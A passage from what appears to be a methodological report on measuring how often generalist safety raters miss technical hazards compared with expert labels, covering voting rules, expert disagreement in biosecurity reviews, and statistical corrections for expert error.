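If each of three raters misses a hazard with probability *m*, independently of the others, a majority vote misses it with probability *m*²(3 − 2*m*). For *m* = 40% this is 35.2%, a small improvement. For *m* = 60% it is 64.8%, which is worse than using one rater. When each rater is more likely than not to miss a hazard, adding voters makes a miss more likely.

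| Independent raters | Majority vote, each misses 40% | Majority vote, each misses 60% | Any one flag counts, each misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 22% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% | 8% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 1% |

An average miss rate can hide the fact that majority voting reduces misses on obvious hazards but increases them on disguised ones. In the planted set described earlier, raters missed 10% of obvious hazards and 60% of disguised ones. A majority vote of three raters would miss 2.8% of the obvious hazards and 64.8% of the disguised ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the overall miss rate would fall slightly, from 35% to 34%, and the developer might conclude that voting was mildly useful. If 90% of real hazards were disguised, voting would raise the overall miss rate from 55% to 59%.

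If raters' errors are independent, counting an item as hazardous when any one rater flags it gives a far lower miss rate, 21.6% for three raters who each miss 60%. The miss rate is much higher when the raters all lack the same knowledge, as the first section explained.

A developer can check which situation it is in by having pairs of generalists label the same known hazards. If each misses a share *m* and both miss a share *q*, the correlation between their misses is

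(*q* − *m*²) ÷ [*m*(1 − *m*)].

The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both raters miss exactly the same hazards. In the first section's example, where 30 of 100 hazards were opaque to all raters and each rater missed 40, *q* is about 31% and the correlation is 0.64. With a correlation that high, the money would be better spent on a different kind of reader.

When most adults can judge the content, agreement among crowdworkers suggests that their label is right. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert labelled 120 comments that crowdworkers had already labelled. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the unanimous comments and 71.8% of the split ones. A developer could reasonably send only the split comments to an expert. The same policy would be risky for technical hazards, because generalists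 with the same gaps in knowledge can all choose the same wrong label.

### Expertise and error on the same task

The closest published match to the paired design comes from computer security. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, had 73 people rate the same 30 software flaws. Of these, 35 were master's students in computer science with no security training, 19 were master's students in information security, and 19 were security professionals with a median of six years' experience. All three groups attended the same introductory seminar, worked from the same short descriptions, and had 90 minutes. They applied the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that divides severity into separate ratings, such as how remotely an attacker can strike and how much confidential data is at risk. The correct answers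 came from the expert group that maintains the standard.

Both security groups did better than the untrained students on the three ratings of impact, which cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system. Their odds of a wrong rating were between 0.34 and 0.47 times those of the untrained students. Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, so the error rates differed by less than these ratios suggest. If untrained students were wrong half the time, a group with an odds ratio of 0.4 would be wrong 29% of the time.

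Professionals had no clear overall advantage over security students. They made far fewer errors than untrained students on one rating, whether an attack needs a user to do something such as click a link, while security students did no better than untrained students on it. Professionals who knew more about attack techniques made fewer errors in rating how an attack reaches its target and how complex it is, but not in rating its impact. This suggests that specialists who label hazards should know the particular kind of hazard, and that recent graduates may sometimes do as well as senior staff.

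Asking raters how sure they are may also help. The untrained students said they were confident in only 26% of their assessments, compared with about half in each security group. Across all groups, confident answers were more often right on two of the three impact ratings. Generalists may therefore have some sense of when they lack the knowledge to rate an item, and an "unsure" button that sends the item to a specialist could catch some misses, but not all. In an example that Allodi and colleagues chose at random, an untrained student got all seven ratings of one flaw wrong and was confident about them.

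The study also shows how to analyse data in which each person labels many items and many people label each item. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and they are not if the same few raters produced them all. Allodi and colleagues instead fitted mixed-effects models. In simplified form, applied to misses, such a model is

log-odds of a miss = baseline + effect of being a specialist + rater effect + item effect.

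The last two terms allow raters to differ in skill and items to differ in difficulty. Five of the seven ratings varied more across flaws than across people. If the same is true of hazards, a developer with a fixed budget should usually add items before adding raters.

It is uncertain how far the results carry over. The participants rated the severity of flaws they knew to be real, which is easier in one respect than noticing a hazard in ordinary text. The odds also count overestimates and underestimates equally as mistakes, although only an underestimate resembles a miss. The untrained students had studied computer science for years, so the gap between crowdworkers and specialists could be larger. The groups came from different universities and workplaces, and may have differed in more than security knowledge. The scoring system is also a somewhat unreliable measure. *Inconsistencies in the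 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a survey of 196 of its users, found that they rated some parts of it inconsistently.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better of two AI answers to 25 questions in their own field, and ten lay people judged the same pairs in each field. An AI judge agreed with lay people 80% of the time, with dietitians 64% and with psychologists 60%. If each group had one verdict per question, lay people and specialists must have preferred different answers on at least four questions in dietetics and five in mental health.

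Raters were asked which answer was better overall, so a difference between the groups can reflect taste as well as knowledge. Some of the specialists' comments do concern harm. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Such an answer may look helpful to a lay reader. But no separate panel set a correct answer, and the percentages are rough because there were ten people per group and 25 questions.

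### A low miss rate without much recognition

The largest comparison of crowdworkers with trained raters concerns harmful videos. Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024), in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, collected 19,422 videos by searching for terms and channels associated with harm. Trained annotators, crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the AI model GPT-4-Turbo labelled each video as harmful or harmless. The trained annotators' labels served as the reference. For the crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo, the final label was the majority of three labels.

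| Compared with the trained annotators | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, majority of three | 25.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, majority of three runs | 35.9% | 25.1% |

The crowd missed fewer harmful videos than the AI model did, but the right-hand column makes it hard to accept Jo and colleagues' conclusion that crowdworkers are better at identifying harmful content. The crowd flagged 75% of the harmful videos and 71% of the harmless ones, so its flags carried almost no information. Someone who flagged three in four videos at random would also miss 25% of the harmful ones. On the *d*′ scale, the crowd scores 0.1 and the AI model 1.0.

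Errors in the reference labels explain little of why the crowd flagged so many harmless videos. Two trained annotators who labelled the same videos agreed 88% of the time, which would happen if each mislabelled about 6% of videos at random. After correcting for errors of that size, the crowd would still have flagged about 69% of truly harmless videos.

The harmless videos were unusually hard to classify because they came from the same search terms as the harmful ones. A search for "suicide", for example, can return a video about prevention. Jo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 800 videos. Half were harmless videos that they had found with everyday terms such as "nature walk" and checked by hand. The crowd's miss rate hardly changed, at 27%, but its false alarm rate dropped to 15%. Higher pay may have contributed, since raters now earned $6 per batch instead of $2. The miss rates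 alone would not have shown this improvement.

Workers did much worse when they had to name the type of harm. For 39% of the videos that the crowd called harmful, no two of the three workers chose the same category. All three groups agreed most often on sexual content (86.1% of the videos). Crowdworkers were most often the only group to disagree on false or misleading information (22.7%), which includes conspiracy theories and unproven medical treatments. This fits the idea that people without training do worst when harm depends on facts that the content doesn't show, although vague boundaries between categories could also explain it.

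The 25.1% mostly reflects training in a labelling policy and the effort that went into applying it. It is not a miss rate for technical hazards, because neither group of raters needed to know any chemistry. The trained annotators who supplied the reference labels were ten undergraduates studying communication. *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak's paper on the dataset, calls them "domain experts", but their expertise was in the study's own definitions of harm, which they had practised at length. Crowdworkers had a short introduction and a five-video screening test, and spent just over a minute on each video.

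The design also isn't fully paired, because one trained annotator labelled most of the videos while three crowdworkers voted on each. The 25.1% therefore reflects the workers' combined vote rather than any individual worker's labels. Krippendorff's alpha among the workers was only 0.21, so they often disagreed with each other.

### Fluent answers and persuasive explanations

A technical answer from an AI model is usually well written whether or not it is safe or correct. Two medical studies tested whether lay people can judge an answer's content without being swayed by how well it is written.

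In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had the AI model GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked on a medical website. The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers written by doctors on the website. They recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments. In one, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing the source and said whether each was valid.

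| Type of answer | Lay people who called it valid |
|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% |
| Written by a doctor | 81% |

If low-accuracy answers count as hazards, lay people missed 87% of them. They rejected these answers more often than the accurate ones (13% of the time versus 5%), but they rejected the doctors' answers most often. They also found the AI answers easier to understand, rating them about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers, and may have taken this clarity as a sign of validity.

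The 87% probably overstates how badly lay people judged. Shekar and colleagues classed an answer as low accuracy if most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse, so the group includes answers that physicians merely doubted. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have lowered their ratings. Physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers for accuracy, while ratings from six others who didn't know it showed no significant difference. The physicians may therefore have been too harsh in some of the lay "misses". This is a reason to hide from the reference panel in hazard labelling which model, if any, wrote a text.

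The study measures belief and trust among participants who imagined themselves as the patient and were not asked to look for danger. A rater with a safety policy is more suspicious and would probably reject more answers. Inaccuracy also differs from hazard, since the most dangerous technical answers are the correct ones. The finding that lay readers had little sense of which answers a physician would question does carry over to safety rating.

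In the other study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 lay people photographs of moles and asked whether each was melanoma (a skin cancer) or harmless. Each participant judged 12 images with and without advice from an AI model, which was right about ten and wrong about two. The advice came in four forms, including one that gave only the prediction and the model's confidence, and another that added an explanation written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. MIT's news office described the same study, so the two universities' reports are not independent evidence.

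A written explanation from the AI raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. A wrong prediction without an explanation lowered it by 14.6 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Overall accuracy again does not show how misses changed. AI advice raised laypeople's accuracy at telling melanomas from harmless moles from 69.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points. Half the images showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about 1 point. The advice mainly reduced false alarms, and people missed melanomas at nearly the same rate as before.

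Wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians had a different and much harder task. They had to name the disease from a photograph, with dozens of possible conditions. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their average accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points.

To deal with this, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and counted the people who were right only when the AI was right. After they adjusted for other differences, this share was about 7 percentage points higher among students, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13. This is weak evidence that expertise protects against wrong AI advice. The count also includes people who ignored the wrong advice and didn't know the answer.

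None of the participants judged whether a text was dangerous. But raters also see persuasive explanations, because a chatbot's answer may include an assurance that the information is harmless or purely educational. A specialist can check that claim against what they know, while a generalist may have no other basis for judging. A developer could test whether the assurance sways generalists by showing the same hazardous answers to two random groups of them, removing the assurance for one group.

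The timing of AI advice may matter too. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis. This figure is rough because each of the eight combinations of advice and order had only about 19 physicians. Still, it takes little effort to have raters record their own label before they see any AI score.

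### The evidence on technical hazards

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that reports how often generalists miss chemical, biological or cyber hazards, measured against specialists' labels. The studies above compare how people with different levels of expertise judge software severity, videos, medical answers and moles, so their percentages cannot be used as miss rates for technical hazards.

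Work on technical content tends to compare specialists with AI models rather than with generalists. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety filter for specialised fields, says that annotators without relevant expertise often struggle with jargon and specialised concepts. That is plausible, but the project's experts checked labels that AI models had produced, so it measured how often experts agreed with AI. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, had three experts in chemical and biological safety independently score 50 harmful responses and 50 records of how models defended against misuse, and compared their scores with an AI judge's. Having generalists score the same 100 items would have shown, at little extra cost, how often they miss hazards that specialists catch.

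Developers may already have miss rates for their own raters. A company that employs both contract annotators and biologists could calculate one from any set of items that both have labelled. It may have commercial reasons not to publish it, and details of which hazards raters overlook could help someone trying to get hazardous content past them. Publishing a single rate for each broad field would reveal much less.

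The labelling would not take long. With 80 hazards and 80 look-alikes at ten minutes each, one specialist reading of every item takes about 27 hours, and a reference panel of three takes another 80. Writing the items would take about 480 hours at three hours each, but SecureBio's BioTIER set already has suitable prompts. Having generalists and a fresh group of specialists label those prompts under the same policy would give a first miss rate for biological requests, though not for answers.

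## When experts disagree or make mistakes

A miss rate is only as reliable as the expert labels it is measured against. If one expert panel would label an answer hazardous and another would not, a generalist's score on that answer depends on which panel the developer hired. Experts also make mistakes, and even a small error rate can badly distort the miss rate when hazards are rare.

### How far biosecurity reviewers disagree

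Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess the same four projects. The reviewers' usual task is to spot "dual use research of concern", which is legitimate biology whose results others could directly misuse to do serious harm. The projects were real entries to iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One team wanted to protect crops using insects, one to extend the genetic code, one to control cockroaches with a fungus, and one to produce the psychedelic drug psilocybin in bacteria.

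Participants could assess as many of the projects as they liked. For each one, they read a description of four to eight pages, answered questions from a US government guide about possible harms and benefits, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. Each project received ratings from 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students.

On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Greene and colleagues had expected experts' ratings to vary less than students', because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no evidence that they did. The experts' estimates of how much of current synthetic biology could be of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

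Participants also chose which of eight measures each team should take, from more training to stopping the project. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on 60% of the measures. Experts endorsed an average of 2.43 measures per project, and two people who endorsed that many at random would agree on about 58%. This rough calculation gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.05, barely better than chance.

Two of the eight experts who assessed the crop project wanted to stop it. US policy requires university panels that review such research to have at least five members. If a quarter of all experts would stop the project, a random panel of five would include none of them (1 − 2/8)⁵ = 23.7% of the time. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the figure is 51.3%. Both estimates are imprecise because they are based on only eight people. The exact 95% confidence interval for two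 in eight is 3% to 65%, so the chance of a panel with no one who would stop the crop project could be anywhere from under 1% to 85%.

Greene and colleagues think they may have overestimated everyday disagreement. They chose projects that had raised concern, while iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous pathogens, so the four projects were probably neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. The reviewers, who rated the projects in 2021, also worked alone and couldn't question the teams, as a real panel could. But the researchers combined the four possible answers about each measure into two, which may have hidden some disagreement. The study therefore suggests that experts may disagree about the borderline items in a hazard set, where they also start from individual votes, but it is weak evidence about the obvious items.

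### Students who saw more danger

The students rated the projects as riskier than the experts did (2.93 points against 2.32). They also endorsed more measures per project (3.61 against 2.43), even though 29% of them, and none of the experts, thought that synthetic biologists are generally too cautious.

Most of the difference in ratings came from the psilocybin project, which the students rated 3.50 on average and the experts 1.80. If a developer had treated ratings of 3 or higher as hazardous, the average student would have flagged this project and the average expert would have passed it. People with less expertise can raise false alarms as well as miss hazards. An illegal drug is an obvious warning sign, and lay raters seem to rely on such signs, as the reactor prompts in the first section suggested.

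Greene and colleagues suggest other explanations. The experts may have doubted that illegal drugs count as a dual-use problem. They may also have seen many promising projects fail and known how much time precautions take.

The study can't show how many dangers the students missed, because nobody knows the true risk of the projects. A group that gives higher ratings on average can still overlook a particular danger. The students also weren't laypeople, because they had recently taken part in the competition. Crowdworkers' ratings could differ from experts' ratings by more than the students' did, in either direction.

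The students were about as confident in their ratings as the experts and reported understanding the projects about as well. An "unsure" button would therefore probably have caught few misses here, though it might have caught some in the study of software flaws.

### A unanimous verdict that did not last

In late 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, whether journals should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Both described experiments that made the virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The papers came from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin.

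On 20 December 2011, the government announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members wrote that they had been unanimous.

About three months later, on 29 and 30 March 2012, the board considered revised versions of both papers. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

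The board had learned more in between. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) mentions a classified security briefing and new findings about the spread of the virus. One author had also clarified that the altered virus was not lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. The government still had no way to share the details only with researchers who needed them, which made the original recommendation harder to carry out.

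The experts had therefore been unanimous earlier even though they lacked important facts. The board's chair, Paul Keim, acknowledged at the time that nobody knew exactly how dangerous the results were, only that they pointed in a dangerous direction (CIDRAP News, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011).

The reversal can't show by itself whether experts are consistent, because the papers had changed and the voters may have changed too. The board had 25 members in December, and 18 people voted in March. Still, a rater who had judged the details of Kawaoka's work safe to publish would have been wrong by the December standard and right by the March one. Developers should record the date of every reference label and have experts review old labels when relevant facts change.

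The six dissenters in March had read the same manuscript as the majority but disagreed about what it showed. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and transmissible through the air, while the minority thought they appeared to. The majority also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, while the minority feared that it might distract them from the mutations that matter in nature. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that scientists outside the board were divided too. The NSABB later wrote that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

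### Facts, risk tolerance and policy

Experts can disagree about the facts, how much risk is acceptable, or what the policy means. A developer needs to know which, because each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

Evidence can settle a dispute about facts, at least in principle, as in the ferret clarification. Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers standard background information, such as how often projects of a given kind succeed and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse them.

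Evidence can't settle a dispute about risk tolerance. Two experts may agree that an answer would save an attacker a week of work but disagree about whether that is too much help. Greene and colleagues point to the US nuclear regulator, which picks a level of risk so low that virtually everyone would accept it and requires plants to meet it. They doubt that anyone can model the risks of biological research well enough to copy this approach directly. For labelling, the simpler remedy is the written threshold described earlier, which experts apply even when they disagree with it.

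Vague policies are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. If the psilocybin dispute was about whether illegal drugs count, one sentence in the instructions would have resolved it. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, found a similar problem among three retina specialists grading photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. Some of them had been counting fatty deposits within twice the standard distance from the centre of vision. They discovered this only when they discussed their grades, and then reassessed all the images it might have affected. The researchers left the original grades for that condition out of their later analyses. A developer who finds such a misunderstanding should correct the policy and have the affected items relabelled, because averaging the votes would mix two definitions.

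A clear policy can still conflict with expert opinion. OpenAI accepts that this happens where experts disagree, and that some high-risk content may get through as a result. It considers this risk sufficiently small because its policy is cautious and more likely to block harmless questions.

OpenAI's red-teaming of ChatGPT agent suggests how widely expert judgments can differ from the company's risk thresholds. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous biological help from the model. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth reviewing. Only 16 of these 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, so at least 94 that an expert had called unsafe fell below them. The red teamers had a reason to submit doubtful cases because they were trying to score as highly as possible, and the thresholds concern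 severe harm. But if the experts' opinions had been the reference labels, a rater who applied OpenAI's thresholds perfectly would have appeared to miss at least 85% of the hazards.

To find out what a dispute is about, the developer can have experts record separately what the text would enable someone to do, how serious that would be, and whether the policy forbids it. If two experts agree on the first two questions but not the third, they disagree about the policy rather than the facts. Greene and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers state what could be harmed and how, rather than give only an overall score. Extra questions don't necessarily change ratings, though. Students in their study rated each project before and after working through the government guide's questions, and the average rating stayed the same.

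### Choosing a rule for disputed items

Some disputes will remain, so the developer needs a rule for turning them into reference labels. The choice of rule can change the miss rate a great deal. In this example, three experts and a group of generalists label the same items, and at least one expert flags 120 of them.

| Experts who flagged the item | Items | Passed by generalists |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 12 (20%) |
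| Two of three | 25 | 15 (60%) |
| One of three | 35 | 28 (80%) |

Suppose the experts discuss the disputed items and agree that 22 of the 25 items with two flags and 8 of the 35 with one flag are hazardous. The generalists had passed 14 of those 22 and 7 of those 8.

| Rule | Hazardous items | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop disputed items | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Majority of the experts | 85 | 27 | 32% |
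| Discussion until they agree | 90 | 33 | 37% |
| Any expert's flag counts | 120 | 55 | 46% |

The generalists' labels are the same in every row, so a developer who tried all four rules and published only one could choose almost any result between 20% and 46%.

Dropping disputed items makes generalists look more accurate than they are, even though it leaves a set that the experts agree on. The hazards that divide experts tend to be the ones that generalists overlook, since a dangerous detail that one specialist in three fails to notice is unlikely to be noticed by someone without training. In the example, dropping the disputed items removes 25 of the majority's 85 hazards but 15 of the 27 misses, so the measured miss rate falls from 32% to 20%.

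Experts can also disagree more often about true hazards than about harmless items. Krause and colleagues found that graders disagreed more often about photographs of eyes that turned out to have disease serious enough for referral. Removing the disputed photographs would have removed a disproportionate number of sick patients. The BioTIER prompts all had consensus approval, so a miss rate measured on them would probably be too low for the same reason.

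A majority vote is simple and protects against one expert's mistake, but it discards hazards that only one expert noticed. The retina specialists first graded the photographs alone, then discussed every disagreement until all three agreed. Measured against that consensus, individual specialists had caught 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had caught 88%. The group identified the other 12% only after discussion. These figures may overstate how well the majority vote performed, because the same three people supplied both the votes and the consensus.

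Discussion works well when one person can show another the cause of a dispute. Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and had a specialist look for the cause of each difference. In 36% of cases, the ophthalmologists had missed tiny swellings in blood vessels, and in 20% the cause was an image artefact such as a speck of dust. A colleague can point to a swelling or to a critical step in a chemical procedure, but a dispute about risk tolerance offers no such evidence, and the most confident or senior person may win.

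Discussion can also make a panel overconfident. Greene and colleagues cite research on group polarisation, in which people who already agree become more certain as they talk. They recommend that each member form a view privately and that all members present their views before the debate begins.

Asking another specialist to break a tie is faster, but Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* against treating that decision as certain. Because a different specialist might have decided the other way, they count the tie-breaker's label as one more expert opinion.

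Counting an item as hazardous if any expert flags it suits a developer who would rather investigate ten harmless answers than overlook one dangerous one. But the number of items counted as hazardous then grows with the size of the panel. If a quarter of all experts would flag an item, the chance of at least one flag is 58% with three experts and 76% with five. Under a majority rule with three experts, the same item has only a 16% chance of being counted as hazardous. Two developers with equally good raters could therefore report different miss rates just because one hired more experts.

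The safest course is to choose one rule before seeing the results, also report the miss rate under the other rules, and publish the first of the two tables above. That table shows where the misses are. It also lets readers judge the generalists more fairly, because even a specialist can't be expected to match a panel whose members disagree.

Elangovan and colleagues show with chest X-rays that a majority label is a less reliable reference when experts disagree. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels for each of 500 X-rays, and three others labelled the same images. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous or nearly so, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. Random guessing would have matched it 50% of the time. On the images that split the five, poor AI models also looked about as good as the radiologists.

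If the split among five experts predicts how other specialists would label an item, a competent specialist would "miss" about 40% of the hazards that only three of the five had flagged. A 40% miss rate among generalists on those items would therefore not be evidence that they lacked training, although the same rate on items that all five experts had flagged would be strong evidence of a gap in knowledge.

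### What expert mistakes do to the miss rate

Even experts who never disagree can be wrong. Suppose 2% of 10,000 items are hazardous. Generalists catch 70% of the hazardous items and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones, while an expert catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%. The expert's mistakes are independent of the generalists'.

| | Truly hazardous | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
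| **Expert calls hazardous** | 180 | 98 | 278 |
| **Of those, generalists passed** | 54 | 96 | 150 |

The generalists appear to miss 150 of 278 hazards, or 54%, but their true miss rate is 30%. Most of the apparent misses are safe items that the expert wrongly flagged.

The hazards that the expert overlooked do no damage here. Because the errors are independent, the 180 hazards that the expert caught are a fair sample of all 200, and the generalists missed 30% of them too. The distortion comes entirely from the expert's 1% false alarm rate, which applies to 9,800 safe items. In general, with prevalence *p*, the generalists' miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *g*, and the expert's catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*,

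apparent miss rate = [*pcm* + (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *g*)] ÷ [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The rarer the hazards, the worse the distortion.

| Prevalence | Apparent miss rate (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 2% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 77% |

Experts' false alarms can badly distort an audit of ordinary traffic. In the basic audit described earlier, experts read 500 passed items and found two hazards. If they had wrongly flagged 1% of safe items, they would have reported about five false hazards. Finding only two suggests that their false alarm rate was lower, but both could still have been mistakes.

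A developer who knows the expert's error rates can correct for them. If the expert calls a share *a* of a pile hazardous, the true share is

(*a* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*).

In the example, the generalists passed 9,664 items, and the expert called 1.55% of them hazardous. The formula gives a true share of 0.62%, or 60 missed hazards. It gives 140 caught hazards among the items the generalists flagged, so the estimated miss rate is the correct 30%.

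However, the correction is very sensitive to the expert's assumed false alarm rate. A developer who assumed a rate of 0.5% instead of 1% would calculate a miss rate of 45%, while one who assumed 1.5% would calculate 4%. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 items, and someone would first have to establish that they are all safe.

Preventing the false alarms is usually better. If a second expert reads everything the first one flagged, and an item counts as hazardous only when both agree, nearly all the false alarms disappear. If the experts' errors are independent, this lowers the apparent miss rate to 30.4% and requires 278 extra readings. As in an audit, the developer should mix the flagged items with others.

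The second expert should also read all 278 items, not just the 150 that the generalists appeared to miss. Rechecking only the apparent misses would give those items two chances to be removed from the count and the apparent catches only one, which would make the estimated miss rate slightly too low, at 28%.

The apparent miss rate also depends on the rule for combining expert labels. If three experts with these error rates label everything independently, a majority vote gives an apparent miss rate of 31%. Counting an item as hazardous when any expert flags it gives 70%, because the three experts' false alarms add up. This makes the second rule a bad way to measure how many hazards generalists miss, even though it is a cautious way to find hazards.

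### When experts and generalists make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that raters' errors are independent, but some hazards are hard for everyone to spot. An expert may be as likely as a generalist to overlook a danger buried in a very long answer, or one so new that no control list or textbook mentions it.

When the generalists miss the same hazards as the expert, the measured miss rate can be too low. Suppose the expert catches 180 of 200 hazards, and the generalists miss 60, including all 20 that the expert overlooked. Only 40 of the generalists' misses are then among the 180 hazards that the expert caught. If the expert raised no false alarms, the measured miss rate would be 40 ÷ 180, or 22%, instead of 30%.

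Experts and generalists can also both flag the same harmless content, for instance because it contains alarming vocabulary. The expert's error then looks like a real hazard that the generalists caught.

| Expert's mistakes | Apparent misses | Apparent hazards | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the generalists' | 150 | 278 | 54% |
| Same hazards overlooked, independent false alarms | 136 | 278 | 49% |
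| Same hazards overlooked, no false alarms | 40 | 180 | 22% |
| Same hazards overlooked, same false alarms | 40 | 278 | 14% |

The true miss rate is 30% in every row, but a developer who sees only the labels doesn't know which row applies. The prevalence of hazards is a rough guide. In ordinary traffic, where hazards are rare, experts' independent false alarms can easily outweigh the effect of shared blind spots, and the measured miss rate is then too high. In a set that is half hazardous, false alarms hardly matter, so shared blind spots make the measured rate too low. With the mistakes in the second row, the measured rate in such a set would be 23%.

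Drawing experts from different institutions, as in a paired comparison, reduces shared blind spots but can't remove them, because a hazard that no specialist yet recognises will be missing from every expert's labels.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

A latent class model can estimate everyone's error rates without treating any label as the truth. It treats each item's real status as unknown ("latent") and finds the combination of prevalence, miss rates and false alarm rates that best explains the labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the version that researchers most often apply to human labellers.

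The calculation usually begins with a guess, such as the majority vote on each item. The computer compares each person's labels with that guess to estimate how often they miss hazards and raise false alarms. It then uses those error rates to calculate the probability that each item is hazardous:

probability = *pH* ÷ [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*S*].

Here *p* is the prevalence, *H* is the chance of seeing exactly these labels on a hazardous item, and *S* is the chance of seeing them on a safe one. The computer multiplies the chances of the individual labels to get *H* and *S*. It then estimates the error rates again, counting an item with a 98% probability of being hazardous as 0.98 of a hazardous item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

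With the error rates from the example above, two experts and a generalist might produce these results:

| Expert A | Expert B | Generalist | Probability that the item is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | Passed | 98% |
| Flagged | Passed | Flagged | 87% |
| Flagged | Passed | Passed | 5% |

The last row shows an advantage of the method: when hazards are rare, a lone expert flag is probably a false alarm, and the model automatically gives it less weight. The model also treats flags from two experts as stronger evidence than flags from one expert and one generalist, whereas a simple vote count would treat them the same.

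*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this type to rank AI systems from human ratings. It keeps the probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no, so a doubtful item counts only partly. The same approach would suit a miss rate, because it doesn't require a verdict on every disputed item. The paper also shows that, with enough items, the ranking no longer depends on which subset of raters is used. This argument assumes that the model describes the raters correctly and that the labels contain enough information to determine its unknowns.

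With three labellers, the model has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three miss rates and three false alarm rates. Three people can label an item in eight ways, and the shares of those eight patterns must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent numbers, just enough to match the unknowns. Two labellers give only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so many different answers would fit equally well. Even with three labellers, the model must assume that they do better than chance, because otherwise swapping "hazardous" and "safe" would fit the data just as well.

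In 1980, in work on diagnostic tests, Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two labellers, using two populations with different rates of disease. A developer could have one generalist and one expert label both a sample of biology questions and a sample of general ones. This gives six independent numbers for six unknowns, which are the prevalence of hazardous content in each sample and each labeller's miss rate and false alarm rate.

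This method works only if each labeller has the same error rates in both samples, which is doubtful for hazards. One sample may contain subtler hazards than the other, and the prevalence effect may also change the miss rates.

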